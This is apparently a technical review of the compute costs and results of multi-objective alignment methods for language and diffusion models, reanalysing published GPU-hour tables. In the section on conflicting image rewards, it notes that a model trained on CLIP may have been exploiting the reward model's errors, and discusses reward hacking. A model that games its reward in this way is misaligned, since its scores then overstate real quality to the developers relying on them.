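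The experiments used models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. One task paired summary quality with brevity, and in 60% of its 92,858 examples the better summary was the longer one. RACO usually improved both objectives, while DPO loss weighting and AMoPO, another method without reward models, tended to improve the objective with more weight and worsen the other. The cap helped most at unequal weights such as 0.8 and 0.2.

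GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses on BeaverTails with those of the two baselines for each of four models, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO won 53% to 77% of the comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, and 47% to 71% when the two objectives had equal weights, falling below half in three of the eight equal-weight tests. RACO therefore seems most useful for keeping a helpful model reasonably safe.

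It still takes one run per preference vector, and computing a separate gradient for each objective uses more memory. The best value of c also varied from 0.4 to 0.8 between models, and finding it takes further runs.

| Method | Models to train for P preferences | Reward models | Responses generated in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | K | 20,000 per online round |
| ParetoHqD | P, on about 150 examples each | K | 10,000 from each of K + 1 models |
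| MODPO | P | K − 1 | None |
| MO-ODPO | 1 | K | Two per prompt, throughout |
| RACO | P | None | None |

Every method in the table that trains a single model requires generating responses. For a few fixed preferences, MODPO or RACO saves the most GPU time, and RACO is the natural choice if people have labeled the pairs on every objective. For many preferences, Rewards-in-Context requires less generation than MO-ODPO, but MO-ODPO produced the better model in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

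### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a stronger model, the teacher. The model in training, the student, writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability of every possible next token at each point in it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

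where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. As in reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own responses, mistakes included, but it gets information at every token instead of one number for the whole response.

Wang and colleagues trained three small student models on math problems. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on ten math tests.

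| Student | Before training | On-policy distillation | GRPO | Distilled RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3% | 56.0% | 57.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7% | 35.3% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

Distillation improved the students quickly, then stopped helping and sometimes made them worse. GRPO was slower but kept improving them. Distillation did relatively badly with the DeepSeek student, whose reasoning style differs from the teacher's. A student has little to learn from a teacher it already resembles, but the teacher's guidance is confusing if the two differ too much.

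Wang and colleagues' method, Distilled RL, still uses the reward. In responses with an above-average reward, it strengthens the update for tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, relative to the rest of the response. Other responses get the ordinary GRPO update. When Wang and colleagues used the teacher's probabilities to adjust the updates for bad responses too, average accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

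A developer can also use distillation to combine specialists, one for each objective, by training a student to minimize the weighted sum of its KL distances from all of them. For each next token, the distribution that minimizes this sum is the rescaled geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities. MOD computes the same mixture, but distillation requires only one model at inference. If the developer also varies the weights during training and includes them in the prompt, one student could learn all the preferences.

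The distillation step itself should take little compute. With two specialists of the student's size, it takes 12 operations per parameter per token: 2 for generation, 4 for running the two teachers and 6 for the update. GRPO without a reference model takes 8, but it needs a group of responses to each prompt. Wang and colleagues found that distillation works about as well with one response per prompt as with eight. Distillation with one response would therefore take about a fifth of the compute per prompt of GRPO with eight (12 operations compared with 64).

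Training the two specialist teachers takes two reinforcement-learning runs, which brings the total to about 2.2 runs. That is far below the 11 runs of a MORLHF grid but more than twice the single run of a conditioned model such as MAESTRO. Distillation saves compute mainly when the specialists already exist or when several students can share them. The tests on mathematics also provide little evidence of how well a student can imitate two teachers that disagree, as specialists in helpfulness and harmlessness would.

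Papers report accuracy more often than measured costs. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with ten self-distillation methods, in which the teacher is the same model with extra information available only during training. Only three of the ten original papers had measured computational cost. The comparison covered household tasks, science experiments, web searches and online shopping, using models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The 132 training runs took 12,124 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 92 per run.

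Each of the ten methods beat GRPO on at least one of the twelve combinations of task and model size. On household tasks with the smallest model, one raised the success rate from 28% to 74%. Averaged over all twelve combinations, though, only two methods scored higher than GRPO (54.3 and 51.3, compared with 49.7). Methods that used more compute were not consistently better. Each result comes from one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

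## Applying the methods to diffusion models

Most of the methods for language models carry over to image generators. But a diffusion model removes noise in steps instead of choosing tokens, so developers first have to decide what counts as an action and how to compute its probability.

### Denoising as a series of actions

The probability of a language model's response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and both PPO and GRPO rely on this. The probability of a diffusion model's finished picture has no such simple formula, because many paths through the noisy stages can lead to the same picture, and summing over all of them takes too much computation.

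Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, trace the usual solution to two methods from 2023, DDPO and DPOK. These treat each denoising step as an action. The state is the current noisy picture, the action is the slightly cleaner picture that follows, and the reward arrives only when the picture is finished. Each step is a small random move with a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. The policy gradient, which is the direction that raises the expected reward, is then

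$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c)\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

where c is the prompt, x_T is pure noise and x₀ is the finished picture. One reward applies to all T steps, so a step that spoiled the picture gets the same credit as one that improved it.

### Adding randomness to Flow-GRPO

Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, are flow models. In training, the noisy picture is a straight-line mixture of a clean picture x₀ and random noise ε, and the network learns to predict the velocity u, the direction from the picture to the noise:

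$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad u = \varepsilon - x_0$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8 in the clean picture and −0.4 in the noise. Halfway, at t = 0.5, its value is 0.2 and its velocity is −1.2. Subtracting half the velocity from 0.2 gives back 0.8.

The usual sampler for these models is deterministic after the initial noise, so each step has only one possible outcome and training can't make a better one more likely. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method, adds fresh Gaussian noise at each step and adjusts the rest of the step to compensate. Each step's outcome then has a probability, and GRPO can compare a group of pictures for the same prompt. The size of the added noise is proportional to √(t/(1 − t)), so it is nine times larger at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.1.

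Zheng and colleagues show that Flow-GRPO uses trial and error to find the direction in which the reward increases. Each update follows the average of advantage times noise. Suppose two pictures branch from the same noisy picture, and the added noise changes a pixel by +0.3 in the first and −0.3 in the second. If the first has an advantage of 1 and the second −1, the average is 0.3, so the model learns to raise that pixel's value.

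This reinforcement learning method needs no value model and works with any reward, but it has two practical drawbacks. It requires a simple, noisy sampler, even though better samplers exist. It also usually trains with classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. Guidance improves the images but doubles the number of network passes.

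### Learning from re-noised pictures

DiffusionNFT, Zheng and colleagues' own method, needs no step probabilities. It generates pictures with any sampler, scores them, discards the intermediate stages, and adds new noise to the finished pictures as in ordinary training. It converts each picture's reward to a number r between 0 and 1, with the average for the prompt at 0.5. The loss is

$$r\,\lVert v^{+} - u\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^{-} - u\rVert^2$$

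$$v^{+} = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta, \qquad v^{-} = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta$$

Here v_θ is the prediction of the model in training, v_old is the prediction of the model that made the pictures, and β sets the strength of the update (not to be confused with the KL coefficient). With β = 1, v⁺ equals v_θ and v⁻ is the reflection of v_θ through v_old. A good picture pulls v_θ toward itself. A bad picture pulls v⁻ toward itself, which pushes v_θ away. At the start of an update, a picture with r = 0.9 pulls with strength 0.8, and one with r = 0.2 pushes with strength 0.6.

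Zheng and colleagues also train without guidance, which halves the number of sampling passes. In comparisons on single rewards, DiffusionNFT reached the same scores as Flow-GRPO 3 to 25 times faster.

Its main weakness is instability. Training on the good pictures alone made the reward collapse almost immediately, although the same approach works fairly well for language models. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *DiffusionART*. The loss assumes that the model's velocity at a noisy picture equals the average velocity implied by its own finished pictures, but the two differ in practice. Good pictures pull the model toward closing this gap and bad ones push it toward widening it, whether or not that improves the reward. If the average r at some noisy picture is 0.7, the pull has a weight of 0.7 and the push 0.3, which leaves a net pull of 0.4.

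DiffusionNFT counteracts this by generating pictures with a slow-moving average of recent models, but the speed at which that average updates needs tuning. Training with Zheng and colleagues' default setting was unstable when the reward checked written text. Wan and colleagues found that settings tuned for one task could cause collapse on FLUX.1.

DiffusionART instead computes a single direction for each prompt, the covariance between the rewards and the finished pictures, and applies it at the noisy stages the model passed through, which removes the unwanted force. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter video model and equal weights on visual quality and motion quality, it needed 12.0 times fewer GPU-hours to reach DiffusionNFT's late-stage reward and 11.7 times fewer to reach that of a faster Flow-GRPO variant. On images, tested with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it only matched the most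 efficient baseline, though without special tuning.

### The cost of one epoch

Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters, using LoRA and pictures 512 pixels wide. Each epoch covers 48 prompts with 24 pictures each, or 1,152 in total. At 10 denoising steps per picture, an epoch takes 11,520 passes through the network. For training on several rewards, they used 40 steps to get better pictures, which raises the total to 46,080 passes.

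These numbers cover only sampling. The program computes the loss at the same timesteps, so it must also run both the old model and the model in training on the re-noised pictures. At the earlier count of 2 operations per parameter for running the model and 6 for an update, sampling is a fifth of the arithmetic. With LoRA the share is closer to a quarter, because the program can skip the gradients of the frozen weights.

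*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) reports that the same model takes 1.75 seconds on an A100 to make a picture with 40 steps and guidance, or about 0.022 seconds per pass. At that rate, sampling for one epoch would take about 4 minutes on an A100 at 10 steps and 17 minutes at 40. Zheng and colleagues' schedule for several rewards had 1,600 iterations. If each iteration is one epoch and the loss covers all 40 timesteps, the whole run would take roughly 1,800 A100-hours. This is an estimate, because they report no total.

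Sampling uses GPUs more efficiently in diffusion models than in language models. Each pass processes the whole image in parallel, and every image takes the same number of steps, so the batch isn't held up by one long response, as it can be in a language model.

Generation can still become the bottleneck when groups are large. Sol-RL, the method in *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), makes 96 pictures per prompt but trains on only the best 12 and the worst 12. It first makes rough versions of all 96 with 6 steps and 4-bit arithmetic, then remakes those 24 from the same starting noise with 10 steps at normal precision. This takes 576 4-bit passes and 240 normal ones, instead of the 960 normal passes needed to make all 96 at normal precision. If the 4-bit passes run four times as fast, the total takes as long as 384 normal passes. That would make generation 2.5 times faster,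 close to the measured speedup of up to 2.4 times.

Li and colleagues also compared five reinforcement-learning methods on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model, giving each the same number of GPU-hours. The score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, rose from 0.46 to 1.53 with Flow-GRPO, 1.67 with DiffusionNFT and 1.76 with Sol-RL. DiffusionNFT's gain was only 13% larger than Flow-GRPO's. This is compatible with the much larger speedups that Zheng and colleagues report, because once progress has slowed, a small difference in score can take many GPU-hours to make up.

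### Using the gradient of the reward

Many image rewards are neural networks, so a program can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, then work back through the denoising steps to calculate how the model's parameters should change. This gives an exact direction for the update, which Flow-GRPO estimates by trial and error. *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2026) cites one such method, AlignProp, as training 25 times faster than DDPO.

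The method can't use a reward that comes from a rule, such as whether a detector finds exactly three apples. It also has to store the intermediate results of every step it passes through, and over many steps the gradients can become extremely large. Developers therefore often apply it only to the last steps, when the layout is settled and mostly details remain.

Reward gradients work well where they are available. *RiDEx* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared DiffusionNFT with ReFL, an older method that uses these gradients, on two models of human preferences. ReFL reached higher peak scores on both HPSv2 (35.8 compared with 34.3) and PickScore (23.9 compared with 22.6).

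RiDEx combines the two approaches. At one stage of denoising, the program uses the reward's gradient to choose a direction. It makes a small move in that direction and an equal move in the opposite direction, then finishes a picture from each. The difference between the two pictures' rewards determines how strongly the model learns from the direction. All the pictures also contribute to the ordinary DiffusionNFT loss.

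Choosing the direction matters because a random one is almost always useless. Stable Diffusion 3.5 represents a picture of this size by 65,536 numbers, so on average only 1/65,536 of a random direction's squared length lies along any particular useful direction. In a test on 256 noisy pictures, moving along the HPSv2 gradient improved the HPSv2 score every time, while random moves improved it 55% of the time.

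For rewards that have no gradient, RiDEx uses the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. This difference is a less precise guide than a gradient, and the savings are much smaller.

### When image rewards conflict

Training on one image reward can lower others. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* when they trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on CLIP alone, which measures how well a picture matches its caption. They tracked three other reward models: ICT, which also concerns the match with the text, and HPS and HP, which predict human preferences. The table also shows how often each reward model picked the picture that people preferred.

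| Reward | Agreement with people | Change after 200 steps | Change after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | +3.4% | +7.3% |
| ICT | 88% | +0.3% | +6.2% |
| HPS | 73% | −0.1% | −2.8% |
| HP | 88% | −0.1% | −4.4% |

The first 200 steps improved the match with the caption while barely lowering the preference scores. Most of the drop in those scores came later, which fits the idea that objectives conflict mainly near the Pareto front. But CLIP's scores match human judgments only slightly more often than chance, so the model may also have been exploiting CLIP's errors. The experiment can't distinguish a real trade-off between accuracy and beauty from reward hacking.

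Ba and colleagues attribute some reward hacking to using the same target for every prompt, since some prompts allow much higher scores than others. Before training, their method generates 50 pictures for each prompt and saves the rewards of those that no other picture dominates. During training, it matches the rewards of new, dominated pictures to these saved rewards using optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. That distance is the loss, and its gradient passes back through the last two denoising steps. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, checks for signs of collapse and drops the reward model responsible.

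They also counted how often a picture from the trained model beat one from the original on all four rewards, and how often it lost on all four. If training had no effect, the two rates would be about equal.

| Training | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HP only | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Best weighted sum | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Average of four specialists | 11.2% | 3.7% |
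| Pareto-guided optimal transport | 17.1% | 2.4% |

By this measure, training on CLIP alone produced no net improvement. The new method did best, but fewer than one in five of its pictures improved on every objective. Its pictures beat the original model's on CLIP only 44% of the time. Human judges preferred its pictures to the original model's in 76% of comparisons and to the HP-only model's in 61%.

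The specialist averages may not be a fair baseline. An average of only the ICT and HP specialists beat the original model on HPS in 83% of cases, although neither specialist alone did so in more than 57%. Averaging can give unexpected results, but a gap this large suggests an error in the merging or the labels.

The new method adds little time. Generating the initial pictures took two hours, about 12% of training time, and each training step took 3% longer.

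### Joint training on five rewards

Zheng and colleagues trained one model on five rewards. One, GenEval, uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colors and positions. Another uses optical character recognition (OCR) to check the spelling of words in the picture. The other three are PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore. The table shows four of the five rewards and ImageReward, which they used only for testing.

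| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.5 | 0.204 | −0.58 |
| Original, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.3 | 0.279 | 0.85 |
| Trained on GenEval | 0.98 | 0.36 | 21.9 | 0.251 | 0.68 |
| Trained on OCR | 0.54 | 0.97 | 21.6 | 0.246 | 0.37 |
| Trained on PickScore | 0.53 | 0.64 | 24.0 | 0.315 | 1.29 |
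| Trained on all five | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.8 | 0.331 | 1.49 |

The GenEval and OCR specialists each did worse than the original model with guidance on every reward in the table except their own, while the PickScore specialist did worse only on GenEval. The joint model came close to each specialist on that specialist's own reward and did better on most of the others. The ImageReward result is encouraging because the model never trained on that reward, although ImageReward also predicts human preferences and so resembles some of the training rewards.

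These objectives appear to conflict much less than helpfulness and harmlessness do in language models. For example, a picture can contain three correctly colored apples and still look good. A single compromise may therefore satisfy most users, which would make serving many different preferences less important.

Zheng and colleagues trained on different combinations of the five rewards in stages, because the rewards need different prompts. For example, a program can check the spelling in a picture only if the prompt asked for text. They began with 800 iterations on PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore, then alternated between adding GenEval and leaving it out, and ended with 100 iterations that added OCR. All the rewards had equal weight, after dividing PickScore by 26. GenEval and OCR probably vary much more between pictures than the other three, so they likely had more influence than their weights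 suggest. The order and length of the stages also have to be tuned, and changing the balance between rewards would take another run.

### Supervised training with reward scores

With the supervised method, a single model can offer any balance between the objectives. Yang and colleagues applied Rewards-in-Context, which writes reward scores into the prompt, to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained it on 120,000 images for 400,000 steps using 8 GPUs. They reported no GPU-hours for this experiment and trained no reinforcement-learning baseline, so their claim that the method needs a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning has been tested only on language models. The number of steps suggests that the image version took a fair amount of compute.

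MIRO applies the same idea during pretraining. Dufour and colleagues took 16 million captioned images and scored each one with seven reward models, covering beauty, human preference, the match with the caption and scientific accuracy. For each reward, they sorted the scores into bins with equal numbers of images. The network receives the bin numbers as extra tokens beside the caption, and training uses the usual loss. Low-scoring images stay in the data, as in Rewards-in-Context.

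To make a picture, the program requests the top bin for every reward and contrasts the result with a request for the bottom bins:

$$\hat{v} = (1+\omega)\,v_\theta(x_t, c, s^{+}) - \omega\,v_\theta(x_t, c, s^{-})$$

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the two sets of requested scores, and ω sets the strength of the contrast between them. The contrast needs two passes per step, as guidance does. Users can change the balance between rewards by requesting a lower bin for some of them.

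Dufour and colleagues trained a model with 0.36 billion parameters using MIRO for 500,000 steps, and another without reward scores for comparison. The MIRO model reached the ordinary model's final scores in far fewer steps: 19 times fewer for the aesthetic score, 6.2 for HPSv2, 3.5 for PickScore and 3.3 for ImageReward. These savings are relative to ordinary pretraining, which doesn't use rewards. The ordinary model imitates the average quality of its data, while users can ask the MIRO model for images like the best in the data, so some of the advantage comes from that request rather than from faster learning.

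MIRO also has a headline figure of 370 times less training compute than FLUX-dev, the 12-billion-parameter version of FLUX.1. The ratio comes from 1,540 trillion operations for FLUX-dev and 4.16 trillion for MIRO, but the results table gives both as inference compute, which is used to run the finished model. A large difference is unsurprising, because MIRO has 33 times fewer parameters and makes pictures only 256 pixels wide, smaller than FLUX-dev usually does. The ratio is not evidence about training compute or about how supervised alignment compares with reinforcement learning.

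On GenEval, MIRO scored 68 out of 100 and FLUX-dev 67. That version of MIRO used detailed machine-written captions for half its data, and an ordinary model with the same captions scored 57. With the original captions, MIRO scored 57 and the ordinary model 52.

Lowering the requested aesthetic score to 0.625 of the maximum raised GenEval from 68 to 75, so requesting the maximum on everything was not the best choice. Yang and colleagues' rule for language models also sets both requests to the maximum when the objectives are weighted equally, so a lower request might have helped there too. MIRO's comparison doesn't include models trained with Flow-GRPO or DiffusionNFT, which reach 95 to 98 on GenEval, but those models are much larger and were trained directly on the benchmark's reward.

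Scoring the 16 million images took 369 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100. One reward model, which answers questions about each image, used 238 of those hours. Writing the new captions took more than twice as long as all the scoring.

Conditioning on reward scores can start late in training. Dufour and colleagues also trained an ordinary model for 450,000 steps and added the reward scores only for the last 50,000. It came close to full MIRO on GenEval (56 compared with 57) and the aesthetic score (6.22 compared with 6.28), but fell further behind on ImageReward (0.88 compared with 1.06).

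This version is the closest to an alignment method, and its step count allows a rough comparison with DiffusionNFT. With 1,024 images per training step, it processed 51 million images at 6 operations per parameter each. A DiffusionNFT run of 1,000 iterations with 10 sampling steps per image makes 11.5 million passes, each with about 10 operations per parameter once training is included. On the same network and image size, the supervised training would need about 2.7 times as much arithmetic, though it might work with fewer training steps. Because one supervised model serves every preference, it would save compute if users otherwise needed at least three separately trained models.

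### Reported GPU-hours

Measured costs exist mostly for single rewards. All the figures below are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Method | Target | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | GenEval, about 0.95 | About 2,000 (A800) |
| A newer method, cited by Bhatnagar | GenEval, 0.95 | About 90 (H100) |
| DiffusionNFT | GenEval, 0.95 | 31 (H200) |
| RiDEx | GenEval, 0.95 | 12 (H200) |
| DiffusionNFT | OCR, 0.93 | 16 (H200) |
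| RiDEx | OCR, 0.93 | 8 (H200) |
| DiffusionNFT | HPSv2, 34.3 | 115 (H200) |
| RiDEx | HPSv2, 34.3 | 7.6 (H200) |
| DiffusionNFT | PickScore, 22.6 | 223 (H200) |
| RiDEx | PickScore, 22.6 | 7.7 (H200) |

The first figure comes from a comment by the owner of the Flow-GRPO code, not from a controlled measurement, but it seems plausible. Bhatnagar counts an A800 as an A100 and one H100 hour as up to three A100 hours. If one H200 hour also equals three A100 hours, DiffusionNFT's 31 hours equal about 94 on an A100. Flow-GRPO would then need 21 times as many hours, close to the largest saving that Zheng and colleagues report.

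RiDEx's 15-fold savings on HPSv2 and 29-fold savings on PickScore are less certain. Yan and colleagues set each target at the highest score their DiffusionNFT run reached, and a run may spend most of its time on the last small gains. Their baseline also seems weak. It peaked at 22.6 on PickScore, while Zheng and colleagues reached 24.0 with the same method and model, almost the same as RiDEx's peak of 24.1. The two groups may have used different test prompts, but the baseline also scored lower on GenEval (0.95 compared with 0.98) and OCR (0.93 compared with 0.97), so the 2.6-fold savings on GenEval and 2.0-fold savings on OCR may also be somewhat too high.

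### Making several pictures instead of training

A developer can avoid training by generating N pictures for each prompt and keeping the best, a method called best-of-N. A reward model or a vision-language model can select it. With several objectives, the developer can rank the pictures by a weighted sum of their scores and change the weights with every request.

Selecting the best of several pictures can't remove conflicts between rewards. When Dufour and colleagues generated 128 pictures with MIRO and kept the one with the highest aesthetic score, the GenEval score fell from 68 to 63. Choosing by ImageReward instead raised it to 75. Training can also reduce the number of pictures that selection needs. The best of 8 pictures from MIRO matched the best of 128 from the ordinary model on ImageReward.

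Best-of-N costs more for every picture, while reinforcement learning costs more only once. Bhatnagar calculates the number of prompts after which training becomes cheaper:

$$M = \frac{3600\,H}{N(g+s) - g}$$

Suppose a picture takes 1.75 seconds to make and 0.04 seconds to judge. If a trained model makes one picture per prompt instead of making and judging 16, it recovers each 1,000 A100 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. Flow-GRPO's 2,000 hours would be recovered after 267,000 prompts. The newer method's 90 H100 hours would be recovered after about 36,000, and by the same conversion RiDEx's 12 H200 hours would be recovered after fewer than 5,000.

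The break-even point depends strongly on N. If 4 pictures were enough, 1,000 GPU-hours of training would save compute overall only after about 665,000 prompts. The calculation also assumes that one trained model suits everyone. If each preference needs its own training run, each run has to reach the break-even point separately.

Best-of-N produces pictures as good as the trained model's for some prompts but not others. Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its Flow-GRPO version on 398 new prompts, and people judged whether the pictures were correct. The table shows the accuracy of the picture chosen by best-of-N minus that of a single picture from the trained model, in percentage points.

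| How the picture was chosen | All prompts | No position requested | Position requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, from 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| Larger vision-language model, from 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| A person, from up to 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

Four fifths of the prompts didn't ask for a position, and for these best-of-N did at least as well as training. A person needed to look at only about 3 of the original model's pictures to find a correct one as often as the trained model made one. This comparison may slightly favor the original model, because one person looked through its pictures for each prompt one after another.

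The choice of judge can reverse the overall result. On the pictures in the first row, an object detector similar to the training reward scored best-of-N 10.8 points behind, about twice the gap that human judges found. A vision-language model similar to the one that chose the pictures scored it 0.5 points ahead.

When a prompt did ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another, people found a correct picture among 8 from the original model for 52% of prompts, while a single picture from the trained model was correct for 92%. Drawing more pictures from the original model helps slowly. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the original missed in 128 attempts, and after 1,024 attempts the original had solved 10 of them. Most of the other 10 combined a position with unusual colors, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

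## Reading and making compute comparisons

The claim that supervised fine-tuning can match multi-objective reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the compute comes from one small table in Rewards-in-Context (Yang et al., 2024). The ratio depends heavily on how many preferences a developer wants to serve, and the methods ranked differently in later measurements.

### Taking apart the best-known figure

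Yang and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama 2 7B to be helpful and harmless. The dataset had 160,000 prompts, and they trained on Nvidia V100s, older GPUs with 32 GB of memory each.

| Method | Models trained | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | Five, one per preference vector | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups | Two, one per objective | 622.7 |
| Rewards-in-Context, offline stage only | One | 54.0 |
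| Rewards-in-Context, one online round | One | 103.6 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two online rounds | One | 153.2 |

The "tenth" is 153.2 divided by 1,477.1. The table doesn't separate the stages of each method, but simple algebra can. MORLHF and Rewarded Soups both begin with one SFT stage, which takes S hours, and then do PPO runs of R hours each:

$$S + 5R = 1477.1, \qquad S + 2R = 622.7$$

The solution is R = 284.8 and S = 53.1. This inference assumes that every PPO run took equally long. It fits the rest of the table, because the offline stage of Rewards-in-Context, which has the same number of steps and the same batch size as SFT, took 54.0 hours. With these values, a PPO run took 5.4 times as long as SFT, which is close to the ratio of about 5 that counting operations gives for PPO with four passes per batch and no separate value model.

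Each online round of Rewards-in-Context added 49.6 GPU-hours. The training in a round has a fifth as many steps as the offline stage, so it should take about 11 GPU-hours. The other 39 probably went into generating and scoring 20,000 answers, at 7.0 GPU-seconds per answer. PPO took 6.4 GPU-seconds per prompt, including updates. The supervised method therefore used less compute overall because it generated only 40,000 answers, compared with about 800,000 for five PPO runs, and not because each answer took less compute.

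With the inferred values, the cost of Rewards-in-Context as a share of MORLHF's is

$$\frac{153.2}{53.1 + 284.8\,P}$$

| Preference vectors (P) | MORLHF, GPU-hours | Rewards-in-Context as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 338 | 45% |
| 2 | 623 | 25% |
| 5 | 1,477 | 10% |
| 11 | 3,186 | 5% |

Compared with MORLHF, Rewards-in-Context would save a developer about half of the GPU-hours for one fixed compromise and 95% for the usual grid of eleven preferences. Yang and colleagues chose five preferences because MORLHF needed so much compute, so the figure of one tenth partly reflects their compute budget. Rewards-in-Context took a quarter of the time of Rewarded Soups, which needs two PPO runs however many preferences it serves.

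The table probably leaves out the time the two reward models needed to score the dataset for the offline stage. These models are about a ninth the size of Llama 2 7B, and based on the number of operations, they would need roughly 4 GPU-hours, but the offline stage took only 0.9 hours longer than SFT. Including the scoring time would barely change the ratios.

### A cheaper PPO run

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published a similar table with MAESTRO, their preference-conditioned model. They used the same base model and mostly the same settings for LoRA, PPO and Rewards-in-Context. They took the prompts from BeaverTails and used 80 GB A100 GPUs.

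| Method | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| MORLHF, eleven preference vectors | 101.94 |
| Panacea | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |

Dividing MORLHF's total by eleven gives 9.27 hours per PPO run, less than half as long as Rewards-in-Context took. In the 2024 table, however, a PPO run took almost twice as long as Rewards-in-Context with two online rounds.

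The size of the dataset explains most of this reversal. BeaverTails supplied 30,000 training prompts, and PPO made one pass over them, so a run generated less than a fifth as many responses as in 2024. The supervised method still used 20,000 offline steps and 20,000 new answers per online round. Lee and colleagues don't list the batch size, but if it was still 8, the offline stage went through the data more than five times.

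This explanation can be tested with the 2024 figures. Scaling the 284.8-hour PPO run down to 30,000 prompts gives 53 hours, which is 52% of the time Rewards-in-Context took with one online round and 35% of the time it took with two. The ratio in the 2026 table, 46%, falls between these two, so the number of prompts is enough to account for the change.

Newer hardware made all the methods faster but changed the ratio between their GPU times only slightly. PPO took 1.1 GPU-seconds per prompt on the A100s, nearly six times less than on the V100s. Rewards-in-Context took five to eight times less than on the V100s, depending on how many online rounds the 2026 runs used.

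A fixed number of supervised steps may not be right for a small dataset. With a single pass over the 30,000 prompts, the offline stage might take about 2 hours, and one online round would bring the total to 11.6 hours. A PPO run preceded by an equally short SFT stage would take 11.2 hours. At that dataset size, the supervised method saves no time over a single reinforcement learning run, and a preference-conditioned model needs only one run.

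### The missing SFT stage

The 2026 table seems to leave SFT time out of its figures for the PPO methods, which matters more than the scoring time. Solving the table's figures in the same way gives 9.27 hours for a PPO run and zero for SFT. Yet Lee and colleagues list an SFT stage of 20,000 steps among their settings, and their PPO methods appear to start from the resulting model. The figure for Rewards-in-Context, by contrast, includes its own supervised training.

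We can only estimate the length of the missing stage. If the 20.12 hours divide between the offline stage and the online rounds as they did in 2024, the offline stage took 10.5 hours with one round or 7.1 with two. SFT has the same number of steps, so it should take about as long.

| Method | As published | With 7.1 hours of SFT | With 10.5 hours of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 101.9 | 109.0 | 112.4 |
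| Panacea, if its figure also omits SFT | 20.4 | 27.5 | 30.9 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.8 | 25.9 | 29.3 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 25.6 | 29.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 16.0 | 19.4 |

Rewards-in-Context moves from fourth place to second. MAESTRO stays first, but its lead over the next method shrinks from more than half to between 3% and 20%, and its compute rises from 9% of MORLHF's to 15% or 17%. If SFT took longer than 11.2 hours, Rewards-in-Context would use the least compute.

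Leaving out the compute for SFT is reasonable for a developer who already has a fine-tuned model and only wants to add reinforcement learning. But it makes the comparison unfair when one of the methods in the table starts from the base model and its total includes all of its supervised training.

Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. MAESTRO took 3% less time than the average MORLHF run, although it generates an eighth more responses. Perhaps its responses were shorter, or the GPUs were less busy during its run.

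### GPU-hours from other papers

The cost table in Evolutionary Soups lists SFT separately, which makes the figures easier to use. Kong and colleagues measured them on Nvidia B200s, recent GPUs with 180 GB of memory. The totals below include SFT.

| Task | Preference vectors | One PPO run | MORLHF | Evolutionary Soups | Rewarded Soups | Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, two objectives | 11 | 10 | 115 | 55 | 25 | 15 |
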